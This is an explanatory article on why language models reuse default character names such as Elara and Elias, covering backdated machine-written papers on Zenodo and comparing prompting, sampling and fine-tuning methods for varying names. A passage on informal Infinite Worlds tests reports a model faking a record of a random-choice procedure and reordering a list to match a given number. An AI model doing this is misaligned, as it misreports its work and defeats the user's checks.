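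The other 1,655 are attributed to two journals that are missing from Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications. Both journals have websites, but the DOIs on these sites don't work, and one of the serial numbers listed there belongs to an established Chinese journal.

The publication dates are also wrong. The uploader enters them, and they range from 2020 to 2023. DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, adds its own timestamp, which the uploader cannot change. For 99% of the records, that timestamp falls in March or April 2026. Researchers often upload older work, so the gap alone is not suspicious, but these papers have no earlier publication that anyone can find. They also arrived at about 25 a day for two months, after one or two a month in 2025. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that someone automated the uploads and deliberately backdated them.

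The most frequent authors are Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, and Liam Chen, with 74. Brzozowski and Chung stress that they found Vasquez at the top of the list without searching for her. But their search was not fully independent of her name, because they had picked the two journals from papers they found by looking for default names. Vasquez is listed on fewer than 5% of the records, and no other leading author's name was a default in their tests of the models. A Claude model may have invented her for these papers, but the list of authors does not establish which model wrote them.

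Brzozowski and Chung counted pages on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, where the surnames of default characters appear together. They did the same for a control group of comparable surnames, such as Ramirez and Weber. The control count stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026, while the count for the default surnames began to rise sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Counts for names associated with Claude, GPT and Gemini rose at the same time, even though the models came out at different times. This suggests that producers of fake papers became more active, whichever model they used.

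Author names are a less reliable way to date an individual paper. One paper on ResearchGate, dated October 2024, lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors, seven months before the release of the Claude model that used the name Elena Vasquez most. Either the date is false or earlier models already used these names.

### Back into the training data

These books, websites and papers could end up in the web text that later base models learn from. Brzozowski told Maiberg that this may soon make names less useful for identifying which model wrote a text, because one model could learn another's default names from its published output. As of May 2026, the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the Zenodo records, but their DOIs are active, and any service that collects DataCite's records can pick them up.

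No one has measured how much text with default names returns in this way. OLMo 3's public data allows a rough calculation, because few people used the name Elara before chatbots did. Hamilton and Mimno found the name 0.7 times per million words in the web text used to train the base model, and 1,221 times per million in the stories they generated. If stories like these made up 0.06% of the web text, they would account for every Elara in it. The true share could be higher if the stories came from models like Claude Haiku 4.5, which rarely uses the name.

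By the same arithmetic, it would take little generated fiction to change the frequency of a rare name. Adding another 0.06% would double the number of Elaras. The name would still be rare in the data as a whole, so simple copying would not make it a default. The new text might matter more if it included published chatbot conversations, where a story directly follows a bare request for one.

The name Elara Voss would be useful for tracking how model-written text returns to training data, since the full name has no known precedent in older books. Researchers could count it in successive collections of web text to see how quickly it spreads. They would have to exclude the growing number of articles about the name, and developers would still need to disclose how much of the remaining text passes their filters.

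## What can a user change through prompts alone?

Most people who write with a chatbot can reword the request, split the work into several requests, or write a small program to handle the requests, but they cannot retrain the model or change its logits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared eight strategies available to these users, including ordinary prompting. They used the same 20 models and four languages as in their counts of default names, and each model wrote about 200 stories with each strategy.

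The table shows how each strategy changed the collision probability, which averages about 0.07 with an ordinary prompt. It also shows the share of characters with a model's most frequent name, and the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in American birth records. The last column compares tokens per story under each strategy with tokens per story under an ordinary prompt, where Mozo Quesada and colleagues report this comparison.

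| Strategy | Change in collision probability | Most frequent name | Real English names | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 20.9% | 52.2% | 1 |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | +0.011 | 22.8% | 45.6% | – |
| Ban on 20 names | −0.051 | 7.9% | 20.2% | 1.34 |
| Names added in a second pass | −0.043 | 10.2% | 39.1% | 2.99 |
| Reviewing agent | −0.060 | 5.0% | 37.7% | 2.76 |
| Speculative naming, no penalty | −0.062 | 4.6% | 42.7% | – |
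| Speculative naming, moderate penalty | −0.065 | 3.4% | 44.0% | 3.28 |
| Speculative naming, strict | −0.067 | 2.6% | 43.7% | 3.30 |

### Asking for less common names

Telling a model to avoid clichéd names does not help. The collision probability rose in 13 of the 20 models and in all four languages, although the average increase was small and could be due to chance. In 18 of 19 models, the most frequent name was still a familiar default. A model writes each story without access to its others, so it has no record of which names it overuses.

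A more elaborate prompt may only replace one default name with another. Smith's *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* describes about 37,500 requests for a random first name, sent to five Claude models in early 2026. When the prompt simply asked for a random male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times. A longer prompt allowed any name from any culture in history and told the model to imagine a uniform distribution. Across the five models, this more than doubled the number of different names. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more repetitive, and the entropy of its answers fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits. Its most common women's names with the simple prompt were Emma, Sophia and Sarah. With the longer prompt and no random text in the request, it answered "Amara" all 105 times.

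Putting random text before the request worked better. The models produced 288 different names in total without it and nearly 800 with the best kind. Four common English words, such as "year fire jacket suppose", increased variety more than a string of random characters did. Some defaults still didn't change. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row, although each request began with a different string of 32 random characters.

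In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested the same idea on 100 requests for lists, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each request 100 times, with and without an unrelated random word in front. For requests that did not ask for the best-known examples, the median number of different answers rose from 18 to 35 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither experiment involved stories, where the rest of the prompt may weaken the effect of a few random words.

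### Banning the usual names

A list of forbidden names has a much larger effect than a general request. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model the 20 names it used most often and told it not to use them. The part of the collision probability due to known names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, but the part due to emergent names rose from 0.002 to 0.014, the highest of any strategy.

Each model had its own replacements:

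| Model | Most frequent name before the ban | Most frequent name after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned against overused phrases | Tiber (47) | Fitzwilliam (51) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones. This is true of Fitzwilliam and Veyra, but not of the averages. On average, displacement cancels only part of the improvement from the ban. The known and emergent parts add up to 0.016 after the ban, compared with 0.073 before it, so the effective number of names rises from about 14 to 61.

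Llama 3.3 70B is an exception, as its collision probability rose from 0.028 to 0.081 when the prompt included a list of forbidden names. The model rarely names its characters, but the list seems to have prompted it to do so, and it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine.

The bigger drawback of a ban is that fewer characters have real names. Their share fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English, from 65.0% to 26.8% in Spanish and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German. A ban therefore suits fantasy better than a story about a family in Ohio. The list of banned names adds only about a third to the number of tokens.

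Players of Infinite Worlds, a text game run by language models, have reached a similar conclusion. *Better Naming for Characters*, on the game's wiki, says that banning a list of names works for those names, but that the model will probably switch to the next most popular group. That may be enough for a single story, but someone generating hundreds would have to keep extending the list.

### Naming the characters last

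Another strategy is to have the model write the story with placeholders such as "CHAR_1", then ask it to name the characters. This reduced the average collision probability by 0.043, but Elara remained the most frequent name in 8 of 19 models. The model still chooses names for each story separately, without access to the names it chose for the others.

The placeholders also make models name characters they would otherwise have left unnamed. This is partly why the average number of different names per model rose from 75 to 209, the highest of any strategy. Llama named few characters without the placeholders, but with them it named 61 characters Kaidën.

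The model doesn't remember its earlier stories, so this strategy adds a reviewing agent that extracts the names from each finished story and looks them up in a database of earlier stories. If the model has already used a name more than three times, or if the name appears in more than 1% of all the stories, the agent sends the story back for revision, up to three times. The two parts of the collision probability fell to 0.002 for known names and 0.008 for emergent ones.

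The reviewing agent uses between 470 and 16,885 tokens per story, so its usage is hard to plan for. On average, though, it uses fewer tokens than speculative naming, and it needs no sample of the model's earlier output. Its main disadvantage is less realistic names, especially in German, where the share of real names fell from 42.7% to 20.8%.

A user could instead paste the earlier stories into the prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* with three groups of models, one of which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models in each group took turns writing, and each was given all the group's earlier stories and told to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories overall were still much more similar to each other than to stories by people. The study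 compared whole narratives and did not count names, which are much easier to avoid than a familiar plot.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *verbalized sampling*, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Before a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user writes "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, and they may differ from the ones the program uses to sample tokens.

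Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical answer for the form of request it receives. Asked for one coffee joke, it tends to give the same joke each time, but asked for five, it gives five different ones because a typical set of jokes is varied. By the same reasoning, a model that nearly always calls a keeper Elias is unlikely to repeat Elias throughout a list of five names. The user then has to choose from the list at random, because always taking the first name could bring Elias back.

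Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 story openings, with 30 continuations for each. They measured how far apart the continuations were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages across models:

| Request | Diversity of stories |
|---|---|
| One story at a time | 22.2 |
| Five stories in a list | 29.6 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 38.2 |
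| The same, over several turns | 36.0 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by 56% to 72%, and people who compared pairs of stories also rated those from the basic version as more different from each other. Across the creative-writing tasks, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below a threshold, and lowering that threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories more varied.

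More than half of the improvement from basic verbalized sampling came from asking for a list, and later experiments cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a plain list often produced more variety than verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for verbalized sampling. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

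Verbalized sampling can also reduce quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares it with direct requests and with prompts to which another model has added creative suggestions. Verbalized sampling produced the most varied answers of the methods used on their own, but an automatic judge's average score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5 Nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. A list of names avoids much of this problem, because the model can still write the story as usual.

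### Speculative naming step by step

Mozo Quesada and colleagues combine placeholders, verbalized sampling and a running count of names in a method they call *speculative naming*. The term refers to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Here, the model drafts names and a program checks how often it has used them. The steps are:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names.
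2. In a second request, it proposes five sets of names for the cast and states a probability for each set.
3. The program gives each name *n* a score, s(n) = max(B(n), R(n)). B(n) is the name's share of characters in the model's ordinary output, and R(n) is its share in the current run. A set's score is the sum of the scores of its names.
4. The program chooses a set at random, with a probability proportional to p × exp(−λs), where *p* is the set's stated probability, *s* is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty.
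5. The program puts the chosen names into the story and adds them to the count for the current run.

Using the larger of the two shares can penalise a name because it was a default before or because it is becoming one now.

At λ = 0 the program ignores past use and follows the stated probabilities. The moderate setting is λ = 10. In the strict setting, the program instead considers only sets in which every name has a score below 0.02 and picks the one with the highest stated probability. If no set qualifies, it picks the set with the lowest score.

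Suppose that Elara has a score of 0.21, Leo 0.09, Tomas 0.01 and all other names 0. With invented probabilities, the choice for a story with two characters might look like this:

| Proposed names | Stated probability (chance at λ = 0) | Score | Chance at λ = 10 | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara and Leo | 40% | 0.30 | 7% | Rejected |
| Elara and Tomas | 24% | 0.22 | 9% | Rejected |
| Mira and Leo | 15% | 0.09 | 20% | Rejected |
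| Judith and Tomas | 12% | 0.01 | 35% | Chosen |
| Agnes and Piotr | 9% | 0 | 29% | Allowed, but less probable |

The penalty cuts Elara's chance of appearing from 64% to 16%. If the program chose Judith for many of the next stories, her score would rise too, and the other sets would become more likely.

In the experiment, the collision probability fell 89% at λ = 0, from 0.073 to 0.008. It fell to 0.005 at λ = 10 and to 0.004 with the strict setting, about 95% below the starting value. The strict setting reduced the probability on every model, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where it fell from 0.188 to 0.006.

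Most of the improvement did not require any memory of past names. Placeholders alone reduced the collision probability by 0.043, and adding the five candidate sets increased the reduction to 0.062. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test a list of five sets without stated probabilities, so it is unclear whether the probabilities contributed.

The running count matters more for models with strong defaults. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the collision probability fell from 0.021 at λ = 0 to 0.007 with the strict setting. At λ = 0, between 9% and 12% of this model's characters were called Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. With a penalty, the name soon disappeared, although Kaelen became the most frequent name at 4% to 6%.

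Speculative naming uses about 2,650 tokens per story, compared with about 800 for an ordinary prompt. Most of the increase comes from making two requests, since adding names in a second pass already uses almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt.

### How much of the cut comes from the way of counting?

The strict setting reduced the known part of the collision probability to zero, but this follows largely from its rule, which excludes those names whenever an alternative is available. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the low emergent part, 0.0036. However, the running count applies the same limit to new names, so that result also follows partly from the rule. The 89% reduction at λ = 0 is better evidence, because the program rejected nothing in that setting.

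The program does not check whether a name is real, so realism needs a separate test. With the strict setting, the share of real names fell from 52.2% to 43.7% in English and hardly changed in German (41.9% compared with 42.7%). This is much better than a ban achieved, and three readers in a small blind test showed no clear preference between these names and the ordinary ones. But the records include many rare names, and the two most frequent names in the strict setting's English stories were Elowen and Kaelen, which do little to make the fiction sound less artificial.

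The main analysis also misses some of the repetition because it counts full names, so characters who share only a first name don't match. With the strict setting, Gemini's three most frequent names were Kaelen Voss (8 characters), Kaelen Thorne (8) and Kaelen Vane (5). These add 132 to the sum in the collision probability when counted as three separate names, but would add 420 if all 21 characters were counted as Kaelen.

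Even when only first names are compared, the strict setting's collision probability is about 86% lower than an ordinary prompt's but barely lower than the reviewing agent's. Only 0.7% of the strict setting's names with a surname begin with a known default, as in Elara Vance, compared with 15% in ordinary output, so few of these names are just an old default with a surname added.

Anyone reproducing the method has to decide which part of a name to count. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say in one passage that the program scores first names and in another that it scores complete names. The 21 Kaelens fit the second description better, because a 2% limit on first names should normally have blocked "Kaelen" much earlier. Scoring each part of a name separately would prevent this kind of reuse.

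The method is also less useful for small projects. The running count has no effect until the program has recorded more than 50 names, and the collision probability fell from 0.012 early in a run to 0.003 later. Someone who wants ten stories would benefit from the placeholders, the candidate sets and the record of the model's old defaults, but not from the running count. With only one run per setting, small differences between settings may be due to chance.

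### Drawing names from an outside list

A simpler approach is to have a program draw names at random from a list, such as a birth register, and put them into the prompt or the placeholders. This doesn't require five candidate sets or a record of earlier stories. If the program draws evenly from *n* names, the expected collision probability is 1/*n*, so a list of 250 first names would match the 0.004 of strict speculative naming. If it draws each name in proportion to its frequency in the register, the stories will reuse names about as often as real people share them.

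Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison, and there seems to be no controlled test of it for names in fiction. The evidence suggests that the program, rather than the model, should make the final choice. When GPT-4o-mini chose from a fixed list of names for SimpleStories, a few still became very common. The Infinite Worlds wiki also warns that a model will probably favour a few names on any list it is given.

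Players of the game also tried to make the model choose names at random by telling it to list several and pick one by number. The model skipped the procedure, produced a false record of following it, or used a different name anyway. In one test, the model had to describe a goddess as Indian for the image generator, then choose her name from nine Irish names and one Indian name. It always chose the Indian name, even when the game supplied a random number, apparently by reordering the list so that the number matched that name. These tests were informal and small, but they show why a random number alone may not be enough.

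Giving the model a different short list of names each time reduces repetition. *HumanLLM* (2026), a benchmark of how models imitate human behaviour, generated more than 11,000 scenarios this way. For each one, a program drew five male and five female names from pools of about 100,000 names each and let the model choose. On average, each name would be offered less than once across all the scenarios, so the model could hardly overuse a name even if it had strong preferences. The drawback is that most names in such a large pool are rare. *HumanLLM* does not measure how varied the resulting names are.

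The closest controlled experiment is by Geng and colleagues, who used random choices to plan whole stories. The model lists the decisions a story requires, such as its setting and main character, and proposes several options for each. A random number generator picks one option, and the model sees that choice before it proposes options for the next decision. On fiction prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.08 on a measure similar to an effective number of different stories, compared with 6.75 when the model chose from its own options. Geng and colleagues examined the model's choices on chat prompts and found that it tended to pick options near the middle of the list.

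They did not report results for names, and their options still came from the model, so some repetition would remain if the same name appeared on most of its lists. In Schipper's test, for example, Isolde was on 35 of 45 lists of ten names for a fantasy heroine. If each name on a list had an equal chance of being chosen, about 8% of the heroines would still be called Isolde. With an outside list, the user could make the name as rare as they wanted.

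Names from an outside list may not fit the story. A random name from an American register may not suit a medieval monk or a family in Lagos, and according to the Infinite Worlds wiki, a list chosen for one country stops working when the player travels to another. With placeholders, the model could label each character with a gender, a period and a place, and the program could draw a name from a suitable register. Speculative naming makes it easier to fit names to the story, because the model already has the story in its context when it proposes them. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same stories, count first names, and ask readers which names suit the characters.

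## What can be changed in sampling or training?

Unlike ordinary users, people who run a model themselves can change how the program draws each token, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also train the model further so that it gives names different probabilities.

### Temperature and min-p

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities at every point in the story, not only where the model chooses a name.

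Suppose that a keeper's name is Elias with a probability of 90%, and that ten other names have 1% each. At every other point in the story only one word fits. That word has a probability of 99.99%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%. With these invented numbers, a story of 850 tokens would turn out like this:

| Temperature | Keepers called Elias | Unsuitable tokens per story (approximate) |
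|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 81% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 60 |
| 2 | 49% | 590 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the story is unreadable, yet two-thirds of the keepers are still called Elias. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, so each of the other names becomes about three times as likely, while each unsuitable token becomes over 700 times as likely. Real text usually allows more than one next word, but it has the same long tail of bad choices.

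*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked to invent a random person, used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem because quality fell sharply.

*Min-p sampling* discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. In the example, a fraction of 0.1 applied after the temperature removes all the unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 2, the ten other names stay just above the cutoff because each has 10.5% of Elias's probability, so the story makes sense and about half of the keepers have another name. At 1.5, each has only 5%, so min-p removes them too and every keeper is called Elias. Min-p cannot distinguish an unusual name from a wrong word, so it can make the repetition worse when there is a strong default.

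The published tests of min-p measure writing quality, not the variety of names. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo rated a fraction of 0.1 at a temperature of 1.5 highest for creative writing. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compares several samplers with always taking the most probable token. Min-p won about half of its comparisons under conditions in which another method, eta-sampling, won almost none. Min-p therefore makes high temperatures usable, but Elias would still be the most common name.

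Another sampler, Exclude Top Choices, removes the most probable tokens above a threshold. Paech and colleagues note that the most probable tokens at a given point are not necessarily the ones a model overuses. The program needs a list to target particular names.

### Going back when a listed name appears

The simplest way to use such a list is to ban tokens, but many names consist of several tokens. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would then also block every other word that starts with that token. Similarly, banning Elara could block Elena if both names start with the token "El".

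Their *Antislop sampler* acts only once the whole word or phrase has appeared:

1. The program goes back to the first token of the phrase.
2. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
3. It applies min-p to the new probabilities and draws again.
4. If the draw produces the same token, the program accepts it and ignores the ban at that point, which prevents an endless loop.

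A weak ban leaves a word in place when nothing else fits. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has a probability of 99% while the next most likely word, "mural", has 0.05%. A ban strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100. "Tapestry" is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", so min-p removes "mural" and the essay remains about tapestries.

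A name usually has many alternatives. In the earlier example, the same weak ban would reduce Elias from 90% to about 8%, because each of the ten other names would become slightly more likely than Elias. But this result depends on those names being equally likely. If Elara had 5% and five others had 1% each, a complete ban on Elias would raise Elara to 50%. Displacement occurs in a sampler because the remaining names share the lost probability in their old proportions.

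Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases, using 1,000 story prompts for each condition. The sampler removed every listed item, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher than before. Ordinary token banning with the longest list lowered the rating from 68 to 28 out of 100. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed items from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

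The sampler slows generation because it has to regenerate part of the text each time it goes back. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 items on the list and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, and a list of 20 names should make the sampler go back far less often. The sampler also needs access to token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial chatbots.

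### Training the ban into the model

Paech and colleagues also use the sampler to produce training data for *Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO), which makes the ban permanent without slowing the model down. Each time the sampler goes back, the program records the story up to that point, the token that began the banned phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. In their example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives are Madelyne, Nadia, Freya and Isolde.

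Training then adjusts the logits for this single choice. If Δ is the logit of an alternative minus the logit of the rejected token, the loss for that alternative is

w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where *m* is a margin and the weight *w* shrinks to zero as Δ reaches *m*. With the default margin of 2, training stops pushing once the alternative is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "Elara". If all four alternatives were exactly at the margin, Elara would have about 3% of the probability shared among the five names.

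Two penalties limit side effects. A loose one keeps the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives near their original values, and a stricter one does the same for all other tokens. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the margin, the model began repeating single words and its writing score fell to 20. When they made the looser penalty much stronger, the writing remained good but only 56% of the listed items disappeared.

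DPO can learn from the same choices, but it handles one alternative at a time and has no margin at which it stops. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Training | Length of list | Reduction in listed items | Score for short pieces | Score for long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
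| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Paech and colleagues report that FTPO reduces quality by less than 1%. That fits the scores for short pieces, but the score for long stories fell by 7% with the shorter list. It rose slightly with the longer one, so some of the difference may be noise. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shorter list and did not fall with the longer one. The method worked almost as well on Mistral Small (89%), but less well on Llama 3.3 70B (66%). The Llama model was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer.

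None of these percentages is for names alone. In the published settings for the 2,000-item list, half the items are single words, including any names, and half are phrases of two or three words.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted character names in stories by a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. The collision probability for this version was 0.044, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary version, so the effective number of names rose from 11 to 23. Elara, the name of 42 characters in the ordinary version's stories, dropped out of the top three. Tiber fell from 68 characters to 47 but remained the most common name, and Elias hardly changed, going from 20 to 18. This may be because Paech and colleagues' method builds its list from stories written for other prompts, so it may miss names that appear mainly in response to these prompts.

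Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that new names become more common as training suppresses the old ones. The evidence from ordinary stories is modest. Flora entered the top three names, with 15 characters called that. Fitzwilliam, their more striking example, became the most frequent name only when the prompt also banned 20 names, and the ordinary Gemma model used it often under that ban too.

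Paech and colleagues' software can counter displacement by generating new stories under the ban and adding any newly overused items to the list. With the published settings, however, it adds no items in later rounds. FTPO's effect may also be limited to English. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that it roughly halved the model's use of its most common English sentence openings but did not affect its use of the most common Spanish one.

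### Preferring good answers that are rare

A developer can avoid lists by making preference tuning favour answers that are both good and unusual. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only how developers choose the pairs for DPO. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The program then picks the most unusual of the highest-scoring answers as the preferred answer and the most typical of the lowest-scoring answers as the rejected one. It can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by the frequency of its words, or by asking another language model.

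In one test of Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), each model generated a person's first name, city of birth and occupation 10,000 times. The number of different first names was 30% of the number of correctly formatted answers for the original Llama 3.1 8B, 12% after ordinary DPO on freshly generated answers, and 52% or 54% after DivPO, depending on the measure of rarity. For GPT-4o it was less than 3%, or about 255 names.

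These percentages understate the improvement over the original Llama. Fewer than half of its answers were in the correct format, which left a smaller sample, and smaller samples tend to contain a higher share of different names. The original Llama produced about 1,400 different names and the DivPO model about 5,200. The most frequent names also became less dominant, and with word frequency as the measure, the average quality score stayed the same. But the test used a single prompt that asked for three facts, and the model had trained on that prompt.

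The test on stories was less direct, because the DivPO model suggested five keywords for a title and the ordinary Llama turned them into a one-paragraph story. At one intermediate setting, the keyword lists were 74.6% more varied than after DPO, a figure the abstract gives for "story diversity". The stories contained only 15% more distinct words, and their quality score was 2% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues did not count the characters' names.

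Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) designed a related method for creative writing. According to Li and colleagues, it adds a deviation term to the DPO objective so that the model learns more from preferred stories that differ from the others for the same prompt.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) independently tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B with their own data. The stories became more varied, including in their names, but fewer than 2% were complete, and human readers rated their quality 1.8 out of 5 on average. It would be unfair to judge the original method by this result alone, because the test compared it with the researchers' own method and a failure this severe may come from their data or settings.

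### A reward for names that other stories don't use

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's DivLM is the only one of these methods that rewards variety in the names stories use. In the first stage, they train the base model on passages from 150 books, then add 60% of the difference between the original assistant's weights and the base model's so that the model can follow instructions. In the second, the model writes ten stories for each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards differences between them in genre, style, tone and named entities, including characters and places.

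For a story with *n* named entities, the last part of the reward is

R = ( 1 − (1/n) Σ (g(v) − 1)/(G − 1) )^h

where *G* is the number of stories in the group, g(v) is the number of them that contain entity *v*, and *h* controls how severe the penalty is. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use G = 10 and h = 5. If Elias is the only named entity in a story and appears in no other, the reward is 1. If he appears in two of the ten stories it is 0.55, and if he appears in six it is only 0.02. Names from the prompt don't count.

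The first version of this reward let a model offset a repeated name by adding new ones, and the number of different entities in ten stories rose from 28 to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos fixed this by limiting how much the extra names could help. With the final version, ten stories by Llama 3.1 8B contained 26 different entities, and the number that appeared in more than one story fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

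Quality did not fall by the study's measures. The share of complete stories dropped from 73% to 11% after the first stage, so training on good fiction was not enough by itself, but it rose to 98.5% after reinforcement learning. Readers gave the final stories an average of 4.0 out of 5. The first stage still helped with variety. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average reward for entities from 0.58 to 0.71, while both stages together raised it to 0.90. For Gemma 2 9B, nearly all the improvement came from the first stage.

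The reward's main weakness for default names is that it compares only stories written for the same prompt. A model that used Elias once in every group of ten stories would receive no penalty, although a tenth of all its stories would have an Elias. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos measured repetition within the same groups, so their results can't show whether this happened. Adding a count of names from earlier prompts to the reward would fix the problem. The correction by Sinha and colleagues, which divides a reward by how common the outcome is, would need the same change.

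Their experiments also show that it helps to specify what should vary. When they replaced the whole diversity reward with the average distance between the stories' embeddings, the reward for entities reached 0.80 instead of 0.90, and the stories' styles were less varied than the original model's.

### Giving the model numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses *mode-conditioned reinforcement learning*. During training, the system prompt gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. The model answers each prompt once in each of six roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality and, if it is good enough, a further reward for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar answer given in another role. The threshold for "good enough" depends on how well the original model answers the same prompt. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching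 language or writing at great length.

The title refers to a test in which the trained model, based on Qwen3 8B, named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, while the original model named 18. Across four benchmarks of scientific ideas and creative writing, its answers were also 76% further apart in meaning than those of the best DivPO model. Its accuracy on seven general tests, including mathematics and knowledge, was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. The reward for quality may explain that gain, but these tests don't measure the quality of fiction. The main results concern general diversity, not characters' names.

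Without a role number, the model behaves much as it did before. This is deliberate, since a question with one correct answer doesn't need six versions, but someone who asks for a story could still get a character called Elias. To vary the names, a developer would have to assign a role at random to each request for fiction. Even then, the training compares different roles with each other and doesn't penalise a role for repeating itself. In the extreme case, if each of the six roles always used one name, there would be only six effective names.

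### Keeping or restoring variety through the data

The remaining two methods change what the model learns from without changing the reward. Springer and colleagues, who showed that supervised fine-tuning can make stories less varied even without preference tuning, propose *annotation-anchored training* to prevent this. The method puts a short description before each document in the base model's training data. The description of one passage from a novel gives the topic as family relationships, the action as departure, and the entities as "Mrs. Sinclair; Whyn; Britts". The base model learns to write a description and then a text that fits it.

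The fine-tuning examples also contain descriptions, but the model receives no penalty for predicting them badly. It learns to turn a description into a good answer without learning to copy the narrow range of subjects in the examples. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates a description and then writes the story. The range of descriptions it generates should still be close to the base model's.

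This may help with names because the description can include them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and ordinary fine-tuning, but there is no separate result for names. Springer and colleagues also report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method takes a lot of work, because a developer has to annotate the original training data and train the base model on it. It also can't add variety that the base model lacks. The experiment did not include a later stage of preference tuning.

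A developer with a finished model could instead fine-tune it on text that already has the desired variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study this with the same collision probability that measures name concentration. They prove that

| C(model) − C(target) | ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

where C is the collision probability of each distribution. If the model's probabilities approach those of the target, its level of repetition must approach the target's too. Fine-tuning moves a model towards its examples, whether they are more varied than the model or less, so this is compatible with the loss of variety that Springer and colleagues found.

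However, the guarantee is weak for names. Suppose human writers have a collision probability of 0.01 and a developer wants the model's to be at most 0.02. The formula guarantees this only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0001, which requires an extremely close match.

In practice, repetition fell well before that point. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

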